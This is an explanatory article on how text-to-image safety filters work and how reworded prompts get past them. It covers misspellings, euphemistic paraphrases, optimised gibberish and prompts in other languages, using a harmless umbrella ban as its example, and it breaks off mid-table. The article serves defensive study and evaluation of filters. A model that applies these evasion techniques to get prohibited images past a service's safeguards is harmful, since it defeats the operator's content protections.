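# Semantic rewriting, token-level edits and nonsense text: how reworded prompts get past text-to-image safety filters

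## How safety filters in image generators work

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that run these generators as public services prohibit some kinds of picture, commonly sexual images, graphic violence and deceptive images of real people, and enforce the rules with software that checks prompts, pictures or both. This software blocks some harmless requests, and it sometimes lets a prohibited one through because it does not recognise the wording. A user may change a letter, use a string of near-gibberish or write a fluent paraphrase, and a filter that stops one of these may miss another because each part of a service checks different things.

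### One prompt, four stages

Suppose a service has banned pictures of umbrellas, and a user types "a woman with a red umbrella at a bus stop". A prompt checker reads the text before any drawing starts and either blocks the request or lets it through. If the request gets through, a text encoder turns the words into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and the generator uses those numbers to guide the drawing. An image checker then inspects the finished picture, and the user sees it only if it passes this second check.

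Jin, Weng and colleagues, in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a benchmark for testing such systems, write the service as three functions: a prompt checker $C_p$, a generator $D$ and an image checker $C_i$. Each checker returns 1 for "allow" and 0 for "block". In slightly adapted notation, the service answers a prompt $p$ with

$$S(p)=\begin{cases} D(p) & \text{if } C_p(p)=1 \text{ and } C_i(D(p))=1\\ \text{no picture} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

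Because both checkers must approve, a prohibited picture gets out only if both miss it, but a harmless one is lost if either wrongly blocks it. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they block 9.75%. The generator runs only after $C_p$ approves, so an early block saves the computing time needed to generate an image. Real services can have more checks than the formula, but all of them must still approve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a service that checks the text twice.

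### What a prompt checker reads

Jin and colleagues sort prompt checkers into keyword rules, small classifiers, commercial moderation services and large language models. This mixes how a filter works with who sells it. The filter's input is what matters for rewording, and sorting by input would remove commercial services as a separate category and add one for filters that work on embeddings.

A keyword filter blocks any prompt that contains a listed word, for example "umbrella". For comparison in *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built a list with substring matching, which also finds listed words inside longer words. Such a list would catch "umbrellas", but it would also block prompts for an umbrellabird or a diagram of an umbrella organisation. It would allow "A commuter under a folding canopy of red nylon", which describes an umbrella without using the word. Keyword lists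 are appealing because they are fast, and the one that Jin and colleagues tried took about a millisecond per prompt.

The other three kinds are learned filters, which are trained on examples. To build a classifier, developers usually take a small language model of the BERT family, show it thousands of prompts labelled "allowed" or "prohibited", and adjust it until the prohibited ones get high scores. The classifier learns patterns that distinguish the two groups, so it can flag a prompt that contains no listed word, provided the prompt resembles something in the training data. Liu and colleagues object that this takes a large labelled dataset and that the ban is fixed once the classifier is trained. A service that adds walking sticks to its umbrella ban needs new examples and another round of training.

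Their own system, Latent Guard, is an embedding filter, and it keeps the list while giving up the string matching. It runs the banned concept and the user's prompt through the generator's own text encoder. A small trained layer then weighs each word of the prompt by its relevance to the concept, so that in "a woman with a red umbrella" the word "umbrella" counts for much and "woman" for little. Out come two embeddings, $h_c$ for the concept and $h_{p,c}$ for the prompt as seen in the light of that concept. The filter blocks the prompt if

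$$D_{\cos}(h_c,\,h_{p,c}) < \gamma \quad \text{for any banned concept } c,$$

where $D_{\cos}$ is the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so zero when they point the same way) and $\gamma$ is a cut-off that the operator picks.

The extra layer is there because the encoder's raw embeddings do not separate permitted from prohibited prompts; the two are mixed together in Liu and colleagues' plots. Training pulls each prohibited prompt towards its concept and pushes away a version of the same sentence with only the prohibited element changed. This teaches the layer to attend to that element and ignore the rest of the sentence. New concepts can be added later by putting their embeddings on the list, without retraining.

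A large language model used as a checker receives the prompt with written instructions, sometimes including a few worked examples, and judges the request as a whole. It can draw on general knowledge, for instance to recognize an umbrella from a description such as "a thing with ribs and a handle that keeps off the rain". This used to seem like too much computation. The seven-billion-parameter model in Liu and colleagues' comparison needed 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added about a millisecond to work that the generator had to do anyway. The extra computation has evidently not stopped large services from using such checks, since OpenAI now runs them before a request reaches its image model.

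### Measures inside the generator

Some safeguards refuse nothing and instead change how the picture is made. Showing where they act requires a closer look at $D$, whose steps *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes for Stable Diffusion, a family of openly available generators. The text encoder of version 1.4 splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), marks the beginning and the end, pads the result to 77 positions and gives each position 768 numbers. The row of numbers at the end mark acts as a summary of the whole prompt. SafeGuider's filter feeds only that row to a small classifier, so the filter is a cross between a classifier and an embedding filter.

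Drawing starts from random noise, which a neural network removes step by step. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's embedding $c$ and once without, and the generator exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,t)+\eta\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,t)\big].$$

Here $z_t$ is the unfinished picture at step $t$, and $\eta$, typically 7.5, sets how strongly the prompt influences it. Steering during generation adds a term to this sum that moves the picture away from prohibited content. Safe Latent Diffusion is the standard example. In concept erasure, developers change the generator's weights before users enter any prompts, so that it no longer draws a prohibited concept. One such method, Erased Stable Diffusion, alters the network's attention mechanisms.

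In the formula for the service, steering and erasure both replace $D$ with a different $D'$ and leave the two checkers unchanged. The bus-stop prompt might then produce a woman standing in the rain with empty hands. Qi and colleagues object that the pictures from harmless prompts also drift away from what the user asked for. Because the checkers are unchanged, neither measure affects how many prompts the prompt checker lets through. They reduce how many of those prompts produce a prohibited picture.

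### Why the text encoder matters

The prompt checker and the text encoder process the same prompt but can interpret it differently. If umbrellas are blocked, a reworded prompt produces one only when the checker misses the reference to an umbrella and the encoder still picks it up. If both miss it, the prompt passes but the picture shows something else. A more capable encoder can therefore allow more rewordings to work, even when the filters stay the same.

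Older open models rely on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to give each picture and its caption similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and XL all use versions of it, and 2.1 uses an open reimplementation. Flux.1, a later open model, pairs CLIP with T5-XXL, a much larger model trained on text. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that in the Stable Diffusion 3 series, CLIP's output includes a single vector that compresses the entire caption, which is used alongside separate features for each token.

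More recent designs often replace CLIP with a language model as the text encoder. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a generator that uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images, because its language and visual representations were already aligned, it had lost little of its skill with text, and image input makes editing possible. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes the same choice with an architecture borrowed from Flux.1, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) moves to the newer Qwen3-VL. *Lens* (2026) uses GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter language model, and reports that a strong language model as encoder let a generator trained only on English captions follow prompts in other languages. A prompt in another language could therefore get past an English keyword list and still produce the image it describes.

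By August 2026, *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) was describing an "overarching shift" towards multimodal language models as encoders. Qwen3.5-4B did better than Qwen3-VL-8B on public tests of multimodal understanding, but in the paper's own trials the generator learned from it much more slowly, so the team kept Qwen3-VL-8B. Not everyone has settled on one family of encoders. *i1* (2026), for example, works with T5 and CLIP encoders as well as Qwen models.

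Less is publicly known about how the most popular generators work. Arena, a site that ranks models by blind votes, ranked OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst first and GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst second for the week of 23 to 29 November 2026, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site. OpenAI's system card for the 2.5 models names no text encoder. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described the company's earlier image generation as embedded natively in GPT-4o, its general model for text, sound and pictures. If the successors keep that design, a full language model interprets the prompt in them too. The Qwen line is better documented but ranks lower, with a Pro version of Qwen Image 2.0 in 26th place that week.

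Much of the experimental work on filters used CLIP-based models, mainly Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. An encoder built on a large language model can probably recover the intended scene from more roundabout descriptions than CLIP can, so results from the older models may understate how well fluent paraphrases work on newer ones. Defenders can also use a language model to check prompts.

### Error rates, thresholds and AUC

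Most learned filters produce a score, and the operator has to choose a threshold score for blocking. The invented counts below illustrate a test of the umbrella filter on 1,000 prompts, 200 of which ask for umbrellas.

| Block at a score of | Umbrella prompts blocked (of 200) | Harmless prompts blocked (of 800) | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 110 | 8 | 55% | 1% |
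| 0.5 or more | 160 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.3 or more | 184 | 160 | 92% | 20% |

The true-positive rate is the share of prohibited prompts that the filter blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly blocks. It is the same filter in all three rows. Lowering the threshold catches more umbrellas and annoys more people who wanted something else, so a true-positive rate on its own says little. (A filter that blocks everything scores 100%.)

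To compare filters without fixing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen prohibited prompt gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Joining the three points in the table with straight lines, and extending the ends to 0% and 100% on both axes, gives an AUC of roughly 0.93. A plain keyword list produces no score, so it gives a single point instead of a curve, which is why Liu and colleagues report only accuracy for theirs.

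A filter can have a high AUC and still miss many prohibited prompts. In Jin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's moderation tool had the highest AUC of any prompt checker, 0.93. It ranked prompts well but caught only 44% of the prohibited ones, because its working threshold was set to block very few harmless prompts (0.14%). A less cautious threshold can block far more harmless prompts than prohibited ones when prohibited prompts are rare. If one prompt in a thousand asks for an umbrella, a filter with the rates in the middle row of the table would rightly block 80 out of 100,000 prompts and wrongly block 4,995.

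All of these rates depend on how accurate the labels are. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used collection of supposedly unsafe prompts, 36.3% turned out to be safe or irrelevant. Under the original labels, a filter that let those prompts through would have been wrongly counted as missing unsafe ones.

### Getting past the filters and getting the picture

The bypass rate is the share of reworded prompts that no filter blocks, whatever the picture shows. It is easy to confuse with end-to-end success, which is the share that pass every filter and also produce a prohibited picture.

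Suppose an image generator bans pictures of umbrellas and receives 100 reworded requests for them. The prompt checker lets 60 through, and 12 of the 60 resulting pictures contain an umbrella. The image checker blocks 9 of those 12 and mistakenly blocks 1 of the other 48. Fifty pictures reach the user, so the bypass rate is 50%. Only three of them show an umbrella, so the end-to-end success rate is 3%. A study that counted the prompt checker alone would report 60%, which is 100% minus that checker's true-positive rate on these prompts.

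Measured bypass rates can be far higher than end-to-end success rates. Jin and colleagues ran 400 prohibited requests through several rewording methods and seven generators, with GPT-4o-mini as the prompt checker and a small classifier as the image checker. The two methods that produce fluent rewordings had bypass rates of 49.75% to 58.5%, but end-to-end success of only 1.75% to 8.25%. A method that replaces individual terms had a bypass rate of 6.75% to 8.25%, and its end-to-end success was identical on every generator. The fluent methods therefore got past the filters about seven times as often, yet the term-replacing method matched or beat them on end-to-end success on six of the seven generators. The term-replacing method's figures call for some caution, because the exact match between its two rates looks more like an artefact of the counting than a fact about the prompts. This doesn't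 affect the finding that the fluent methods had low end-to-end success.

OpenAI's system card provides figures for the same calculation on a commercial service. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke violations, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst returned a safe picture 77.0% of the time, the filters blocked 21.9%, and a prohibited picture would have reached the user in 1.09%. The bypass rate is therefore 78%, and the end-to-end success rate is about 1%. These figures come from OpenAI's own automated evaluation, and the company says its labels may contain errors.

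End-to-end success also depends on who decides whether a picture is prohibited. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o decide and then had people check. The people never counted more prohibited pictures than GPT-4o did, and often counted slightly fewer. Their formal definition of a successful attack also requires the picture to match the original request. If umbrellas are banned and the request was for a woman with an umbrella at a bus stop, a picture of an umbrella in an empty desert would not count as a success.

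## Three kinds of rewording and how much each changes the words

Rewording a prompt can change anything from one letter to almost every word. Most of the rewordings that researchers have tried on image filters fall into three kinds. A token-level edit changes one or a few words or characters and leaves the rest of the prompt alone. A noise-level prompt replaces the original with optimised, mostly meaningless text. (This "noise" is unrelated to the random noise from which a diffusion model starts a picture.) Semantic rewriting describes the same scene fluently in other words.

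### What each kind keeps and gives up

Suppose someone sends "a man holding a red umbrella in the rain" to the service that has banned umbrellas, and the keyword list blocks it.

Misspelling the banned word as "umbrela" is a token-level edit. The other eight words are unchanged, and anyone can still read the sentence. The edit only removes the exact match with the keyword list. A learned filter can still use the man, the rain and something red in his hand. But a small edit doesn't always make a small change in the picture. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which adding five random characters to a prompt significantly altered the result.

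A noise-level prompt has none of the original words or grammar, and people can't understand it. It keeps only the original prompt's approximate position among the encoder's embeddings. For example, some meaningless strings have embeddings close to the one for a man with an umbrella, so the generator may draw him.

Semantic rewriting replaces most of the words but leaves the prompt grammatical, as in "a man walking through a downpour under a scarlet canopy on a stick". It is supposed to preserve the scene too, but even this short example changes it. The man is now walking, and the canopy is no longer described as something he is holding. A generator could reasonably draw him passing under a shop awning.

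### Characters, words and sentences

Researchers who tried to fool text classifiers had already sorted changes by size, into character, word and sentence level. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020) called it astounding that changing a single character could alter a model's prediction. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) points out that spell-checking is an easy defence against such changes. Word changes such as synonyms are harder for people to notice and for software to stop. Opinions differ about sentence-level changes, which are mostly paraphrases. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) leaves them out because they are generally large and people can perceive them, while *Modeling the Attack* (2025), on detecting machine-written text, calls this the most sophisticated level. Both can be right, because a paraphrase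 is easy to spot when compared with the original, which a prompt checker never sees.

Token-level edits cover the old character and word levels, and semantic rewriting belongs to the sentence level. Noise-level prompts do not clearly fit any of these levels. Zhang and colleagues, who apply the old levels to image prompts, also put them at the sentence level because the whole prompt changes. This puts optimised gibberish in the same class as fluent rewriting by a language model. The survey notes the difference in fluency and says that a grammar detector could catch the ungrammatical prompts. Defenders have good reason to treat the two separately, because the same detector would be of little use against a well-written paraphrase.

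### Counting the changes

Two simple measures put a number on how much of a prompt has changed. The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Write $a_i$ for the $i$-th symbol of the first text, $b_j$ for the $j$-th symbol of the second, and $d(i,j)$ for the distance between their first $i$ and first $j$ symbols. Then $d(i,0)=i$, $d(0,j)=j$, and

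$$d(i,j)=\min\begin{cases} d(i-1,j)+1 & \text{(delete } a_i)\\ d(i,j-1)+1 & \text{(insert } b_j)\\ d(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j] & \text{(keep or substitute)}\end{cases}$$

where the square bracket is 1 if the two symbols differ and 0 if they match. A computer fills in a table of these values from the shortest beginnings upwards, and the last entry is the answer. The symbols can be characters or whole words. Counted in characters, "umbrella" and "umbrela" are 1 apart.

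Lexical overlap, also known as the Jaccard index, ignores order and repetition. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of distinct words in the two prompts,

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. It runs from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (the same set of words). The umbrella prompt has nine words but only eight distinct ones, because "a" occurs twice. The misspelt version also has eight. They share seven, and nine different words occur between them, so the overlap is 7/9, or 0.78.

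The table compares five new prompts with the original. The gibberish in it is random and only illustrates the arithmetic.

| New prompt | Edit distance in words | Shared words / all distinct words | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man holding a red umbrela in the rain | 1 | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| a man holding a red balloon in the rain | 1 | 7/9 | 0.78 |
| plinth vorsk ember tando quill osk ferrun dabble | 9 | 0/16 | 0 |
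| a man walking through a downpour under a scarlet canopy on a stick | 10 | 2/16 | 0.13 |
| a man selling oranges from a cart beside a church on a hill | 10 | 2/16 | 0.13 |

The paraphrase has a larger edit distance from the original than the gibberish does (10 against 9), but only because the paraphrase is longer. Dividing each distance by the length of the longer prompt in each pair reverses the order, giving 0.77 (10/13) for the paraphrase and 1 (9/9) for the gibberish. Overlap separates the three kinds more clearly and doesn't need this correction here.

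The same pattern holds for real test prompts. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2026, revised from a 2025 preprint), Chen, Lin and colleagues reported average overlaps of 0.78 to 0.89 for token-level edits, 0.12 and 0.23 for two sets of semantic rewritings, and 0.004 for noise-level prompts. The names of the three families also come from this paper.

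It is tempting to read an overlap of 0.23 as "77% of the words replaced", but that overstates the change. If a prompt has $n$ distinct words and someone replaces $k$ of them with new ones, the two prompts share $n-k$ words, and $n+k$ words occur in either, so

$$J=\frac{n-k}{n+k}.$$

The formula counts each replacement twice, as a word lost and a word gained, so an overlap of 0.23 means that about 63% of the words are new, and overlaps from 0.78 to 0.89 mean that roughly 6% to 12% are. The score also depends on the prompt's length. Replacing one word gives 0.78 in a prompt with eight distinct words and 0.90 in a prompt with twenty.

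### What the counts miss

Neither measure accounts for what the words mean. In the table, the man with a balloon and the orange-seller are harmless changes of subject, yet the first scores the same as the man with a misspelt umbrella and the second scores the same as the paraphrase. Neither a low nor a high overlap is therefore evidence that a changed prompt still makes a banned request.

Overlap also doesn't measure who does what. "A red umbrella holding a man in the rain" uses the same eight distinct words as the original, so it scores 1, the maximum. Edit distance does reflect the new order, giving 4, but it doesn't distinguish a reordering that changes the scene, like this one, from one that doesn't.

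A fluent paraphrase can also score high. Qi and colleagues illustrate how a text encoder works with the prompt "A man holding a red umbrella while walking in the rain". It is fluent and close in meaning to the original, and its overlap is 8/10, or 0.80, well inside the token-level band. A keyword list that blocked "umbrella" would still catch it. In the deeper layers of the encoder, they found that the end mark, which summarises the prompt, attends mostly to words such as "man", "umbrella" and "walking". Lexical overlap, by contrast, gives "the" the same weight as "umbrella". Dropping "a", "in" and "the" before counting lowers the misspelt prompt's score from 0.78 to 4/6, or 0.67, although the edit is the same. Overlap figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the text was prepared in the same way.

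Both measures also require the original text and the reworded version. A researcher has both, but a safety filter receives only what the user typed, so it can't use low overlap as a reason to block a prompt. The measures are useful for describing a set of test prompts, but a filter has to rely on properties of a single text, such as whether it reads like language.

### Where the borders blur

Replacing one phrase in the umbrella prompt gives "a man holding a red folding canopy in the rain". This is a token-level edit by the amount of text changed, with an edit distance of 2 words and an overlap of 7/10. But it works as semantic rewriting because, unlike a misspelling, it relies on the reader or the encoder to understand that a folding canopy held in the rain is an umbrella.

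A fixed cut-off can classify the same edit differently depending on the length of the prompt. If an overlap above 0.5 counted as token-level, replacing "umbrella" with "folding canopy" would be a token-level edit in the earlier example, where the overlap is 0.70. In the shorter prompt "a red umbrella", the same swap gives an overlap of 2/5, or 0.40, and would count as semantic rewriting.

Qi and colleagues avoid the problem by using only two classes. Vocabulary substitution replaces explicit terms with implicit expressions, euphemisms or antonyms and keeps the language natural. Symbol injection adds innocuous-looking strings that the encoder places near prohibited content. The folding canopy and the long paraphrase clearly belong to the first class, and gibberish belongs to the second. A plain misspelling fits neither very well, since it is not an implicit expression and nobody has optimised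 it.

Their measurements give this division some support. They compared the encoder's summaries of harmless prompts with its summaries of each class, using a score on which 0 means that two groups have the same distribution. The score was 0.993 for symbol injection and 0.496 for vocabulary substitution, so the encoder's summaries of gibberish differ more from those of harmless prompts than its summaries of natural rewording do. But each class came from a single dataset, so some of the gap between the classes may reflect how the two teams assembled their datasets.

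Papers also disagree about individual methods. Zhang and colleagues classify SneakyPrompt, which replaces sensitive words, under word-level changes. Qi and colleagues group it with euphemisms under vocabulary substitution, a class they describe as preserving natural language. Yet the survey concludes that all but four of the methods it reviews for getting past safeguards produce ungrammatical prompts, and SneakyPrompt is not one of the four exceptions. This disagreement is about what the prompts look like, so settling it would require reading a sample of them rather than refining the definitions.

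The vocabulary-substitution class also includes I2P, the collection in which Jin and colleagues found many harmless prompts. Its prompts came from online communities and aren't paired with blocked originals, so overlap and edit distance can't be computed, and the prompts may not be rewordings at all.

Jin and colleagues classify attacks by access. White-box methods need access to the model's internals, while black-box methods need only to send prompts and see the results. This classification helps a company judge who could attack its service, but it doesn't describe how the prompts are worded. It is also a weaker guide to risk than it seems, because some methods listed by Zhang and colleagues prepare prompts on an open model and then try them on a closed one.

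In work on chatbots, "token-level" can mean nearly the opposite of what it means here. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for attacks that optimise part of the input until that part is unintelligible, and contrasts them with "prompt-level" attacks, which change the whole prompt and usually remain readable. A finding that token-level attacks in this sense are easy to spot by eye applies to gibberish, not to a changed letter or a well-chosen synonym. Prompts can also mix kinds of rewording. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) puts combinations in a separate "multi-level" class, where a paraphrase with one misspelt word would belong.

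### When one kind seems to beat another

When a paper reports that one family gets past filters more often than another, the result can depend on how the paper classifies the disputed methods. In a hypothetical test, two token-level methods have bypass rates of 20% and 30%, two semantic methods have rates of 35% and 45%, and a method that swaps single phrases has a rate of 80%. If the phrase-swapping method counts as token-level, the token-level methods average 43% and the semantic methods 40%. If it counts as semantic, the averages are 25% for token-level and 53% for semantic.

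Even with agreed labels, the success rates may not measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing them. The rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and they must estimate them accurately. Their examples come from chatbots. In one published comparison, a method scored 89% against 31% for a rival, but the winner had in effect 392 chances per request and the rival had one. If a single try works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

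$$1-0.99^{392}\approx 0.98.$$

A method that rarely works can look very effective if it gets enough tries. This also applies to image generators, which can draw a different picture each time they receive the same prompt. A comparison of noise-level prompts with paraphrases should therefore use the same number of prompts and pictures per request for both.

The second condition concerns whoever decides whether an attempt succeeded. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. A judge that recognises a share $t$ of real successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of failures will report, on average,

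$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose gibberish and paraphrase both truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge correctly counts 90% of the real successes for each. If it also wrongly counts 2% of the failures from paraphrase but 10% of those from gibberish, it will report success rates of 10.8% for paraphrase and 18% for gibberish, even though the two methods are equally effective. Chouldechova and colleagues think something like this may happen with chatbots, because nonsense text can lead the model to give odd answers that a judge wrongly counts as successes. It is still unclear whether judges of images make the same mistake. The remedy is to have people check a sample of verdicts separately for each method.

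*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) objects that this critique is qualitative and leaves open how large the resulting gap in the evidence is. The objection is fair, so the critique can't be used to dismiss every reported difference. A gap of a few percentage points between two families could easily come from how the methods were sorted, the number of tries or the judge, but a fifty-point gap that appears for every method in a family, with equal tries, is much harder to explain that way. The most useful papers for a defender give results for each method, along with the overlap and some measure of readability, so that readers can regroup the methods and check whether the ranking stays the same.

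## Coherence: why nonsense text gives itself away

A prompt checker can judge coherence, or how much a text reads like natural language, from a single text. Noise-level prompts have low coherence. The usual measure is perplexity, which is calculated using language models, programs that predict the next word of a text.

### Perplexity

A language model works through a text from left to right and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity uses only the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. If the text has $m$ tokens and the model gave the $i$-th one probability $p_i$, then

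$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\Big)=\sqrt[m]{\frac{1}{p_1p_2\cdots p_m}}.$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model predicted the text as well, on average, as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens at each step. Predictable text has low perplexity. The table calculates perplexity for three short prompts, using invented probabilities and counting each word as one token.

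| Text | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| holding a red umbrella | 0.1, 0.5, 0.05, 0.04 | $10^{-4}$ | 10 |
| holding a red umbrela | 0.1, 0.5, 0.05, 0.000004 | $10^{-8}$ | 100 |
| vorsk ember tando quill | 0.0001 each | $10^{-16}$ | 10,000 |

The misspelling multiplies the score by ten, but only because the prompt is so short. In a forty-word prompt that also starts at 10, the same misspelling gives about 12.6. Perplexity is therefore a poor detector of token-level edits in longer prompts. *Text vectorization via transformer-based language models and n-gram perplexities* (2023) points out that a single score for the whole text also doesn't show where the unlikely token was. A good text with one typo can get the same score as a text that is mildly odd throughout. Some filters therefore average over short windows and flag the prompt if any window scores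 too high.

### Why a generator responds to text that people can't read

Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's image generator, drew birds when someone typed "Apoploe vesrreaitais". They suggested that the model had a vocabulary of its own, but acknowledged that their evidence was thin. A second phrase, supposedly meaning insects, produced bugs in only about half of the pictures, and phrases that worked reliably were hard to find. They guessed that the text encoder places the bird phrase close to the word "bird".

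Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offers a more ordinary explanation. Text encoders split unfamiliar words into pieces, and the bird phrase begins with some of the same pieces as Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. If that is why the phrase produces birds, "hidden vocabulary" is a misleading name, because the effect comes from parts of real words.

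Even a word's spelling can carry some visual meaning. The nonsense word "Crungus" produced much the same creature in several generators. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes that it borrows from words such as "crush" and "fungus" and from the Latin ending "-us", which is plausible but hard to establish from one word. In a more controlled test, *Kiki or Bouba?* (Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2023) used 648 pseudowords, half built from letters whose sounds people associate with sharp shapes ("kitaki") and half from letters they associate with round ones ("bodubo"). It compared the words, or pictures generated from them, with adjectives such as "spiky" and "plump". CLIP and Stable Diffusion both showed the same associations as people. This explains only a little of how a noise-level prompt can produce something as specific as a man with an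 umbrella.

In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 a weighted average of the embeddings of two prompts, such as "a photo of a spider" and "a photo of an armour". With equal weights, 62% of the pairs produced blends, meaning that at least two pictures out of ten showed both things. The generator thus drew recognisable objects from embeddings that matched neither prompt, and it has no step that checks whether an embedding comes from readable text.

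Optimised nonsense exploits the same gap. The optimisation favours text whose embedding is close to the target's, and it ignores readability unless someone adds a requirement for it. Very few of the possible token sequences read as English, so the result almost never does. A language model trained on ordinary writing gives those tokens low probabilities. As *Language Models* (2023) explains, perplexity is generally lower the more a text resembles the model's training data.

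Newer generators may depend even less on a prompt's grammar. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's embedding with its average over unrelated sentences with the word in the same position. This keeps the word and its position but removes all the information the encoder had added from the rest of the prompt. With Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, an automated judge rated the resulting pictures no worse than the normal ones in at least 65% of comparisons on most tests. For the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, the figures were 0.2% and 4%.

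So the image model in a newer system can assemble much of the scene itself from separate words. The study left out test prompts with misspellings and rare words because the generators often failed on those even with full embeddings. Its results apply to ordinary words and don't show that newer generators respond better to invented ones.

### What a perplexity check catches and misses

Most of the evidence on perplexity filters comes from chatbots. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) set the cut-off at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through. It caught every prompt that contained optimised gibberish, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. A perplexity check on the umbrella service would similarly allow "a man holding a red umbrella in the rain",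 because the prompt is good English. A perplexity check can therefore only supplement a filter that looks at content.

A perplexity filter doesn't help with fluent rewording either. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of chatbot defences, ran a perplexity detector on 3,000 records of semantic attacks. The detector flagged none of them at any of the five thresholds tested, although 346 of the attacks had succeeded. The audit blames the way the detector was deployed rather than its design, since its inventors had said that it doesn't work on prompts written by people. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise expects such a filter to work only on text that people can't interpret. Even on that kind of text, the filter can fail. When the optimisation in *Baseline Defenses* also aimed for low perplexity, the prompts could almost always pass the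 plain filter, though they passed the windowed version less reliably.

For image services, false positives may be the bigger problem, because harmless image prompts are often short and don't look much like prose. *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2, an early language model, to measure the perplexity of 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most passages shorter than 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000, and scores became relatively stable only above 100 tokens. One ten-token sentence about the emperor Nero scored 187.9 by itself and 60.6 when joined to the sentence before it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has room for only 77 tokens, so all its prompts fall in the less stable range.

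Many people also write image prompts as lists of keywords, for example "woman, red umbrella, bus stop, rain, film grain, soft light". Such a list makes sense, but it isn't a sentence. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) reports that the original prompts in I2P, which people had written for image generators, had a mean perplexity of 505 and that a gibberish detector flagged 51% of them. Removing all punctuation from the Wikipedia passages also raised their mean perplexity, from 169.3 to 690.2, although a standard deviation of about 4,700 suggests that a few extreme passages account for much of the rise.

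Other languages cause the same problem. A model trained mostly on English will assign a low probability to a Welsh prompt, however well written. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) lists multilingual text, technical documents and specialist jargon among the harmless inputs that can score high. The Gemini report adds code, web links and mathematics, and says a single threshold probably wouldn't work for them. An operator could set a separate threshold for each language, or use a language model trained on real image prompts. The second option should lower the scores of harmless keyword lists, but it would need testing.

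A low perplexity score doesn't prove that a prompt makes sense, either. *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?* (2022) found that adding a long run of nonsense words before a fluent Chinese sentence lowered the score from 17.21 to 5.85. Wang and colleagues found that repetition also lowered perplexity while making the text worse.

### Twelve prompt checkers, tested on ordinary and nonsense prompts

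A learned filter could react to incoherence without calculating perplexity at all. JailbreakDiffBench offers some evidence on this, because Jin and colleagues tested twelve prompt checkers on both ordinary prompts and noise-level ones. They used 10,000 harmless prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' requests, and 3,750 harmful prompts from several sources. Five people labelled each prompt, with the majority deciding. Another 2,000 prompts came from an existing noise-level dataset, in two versions: as the optimisation had left them, and with non-dictionary words removed. (The supplement by Jin and colleagues gives 2,000 harmless prompts instead of 10,000, but the reported accuracies fit the larger number.)

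Recall in the table is the true-positive rate. The first column covers all 5,750 prohibited prompts, including the noise-level ones. "With examples" means the model's instructions included sample prompts.

| Checker | Recall, all prohibited | False-positive rate | Recall, sexual content | Recall, noise-level | Recall, noise-level without non-dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
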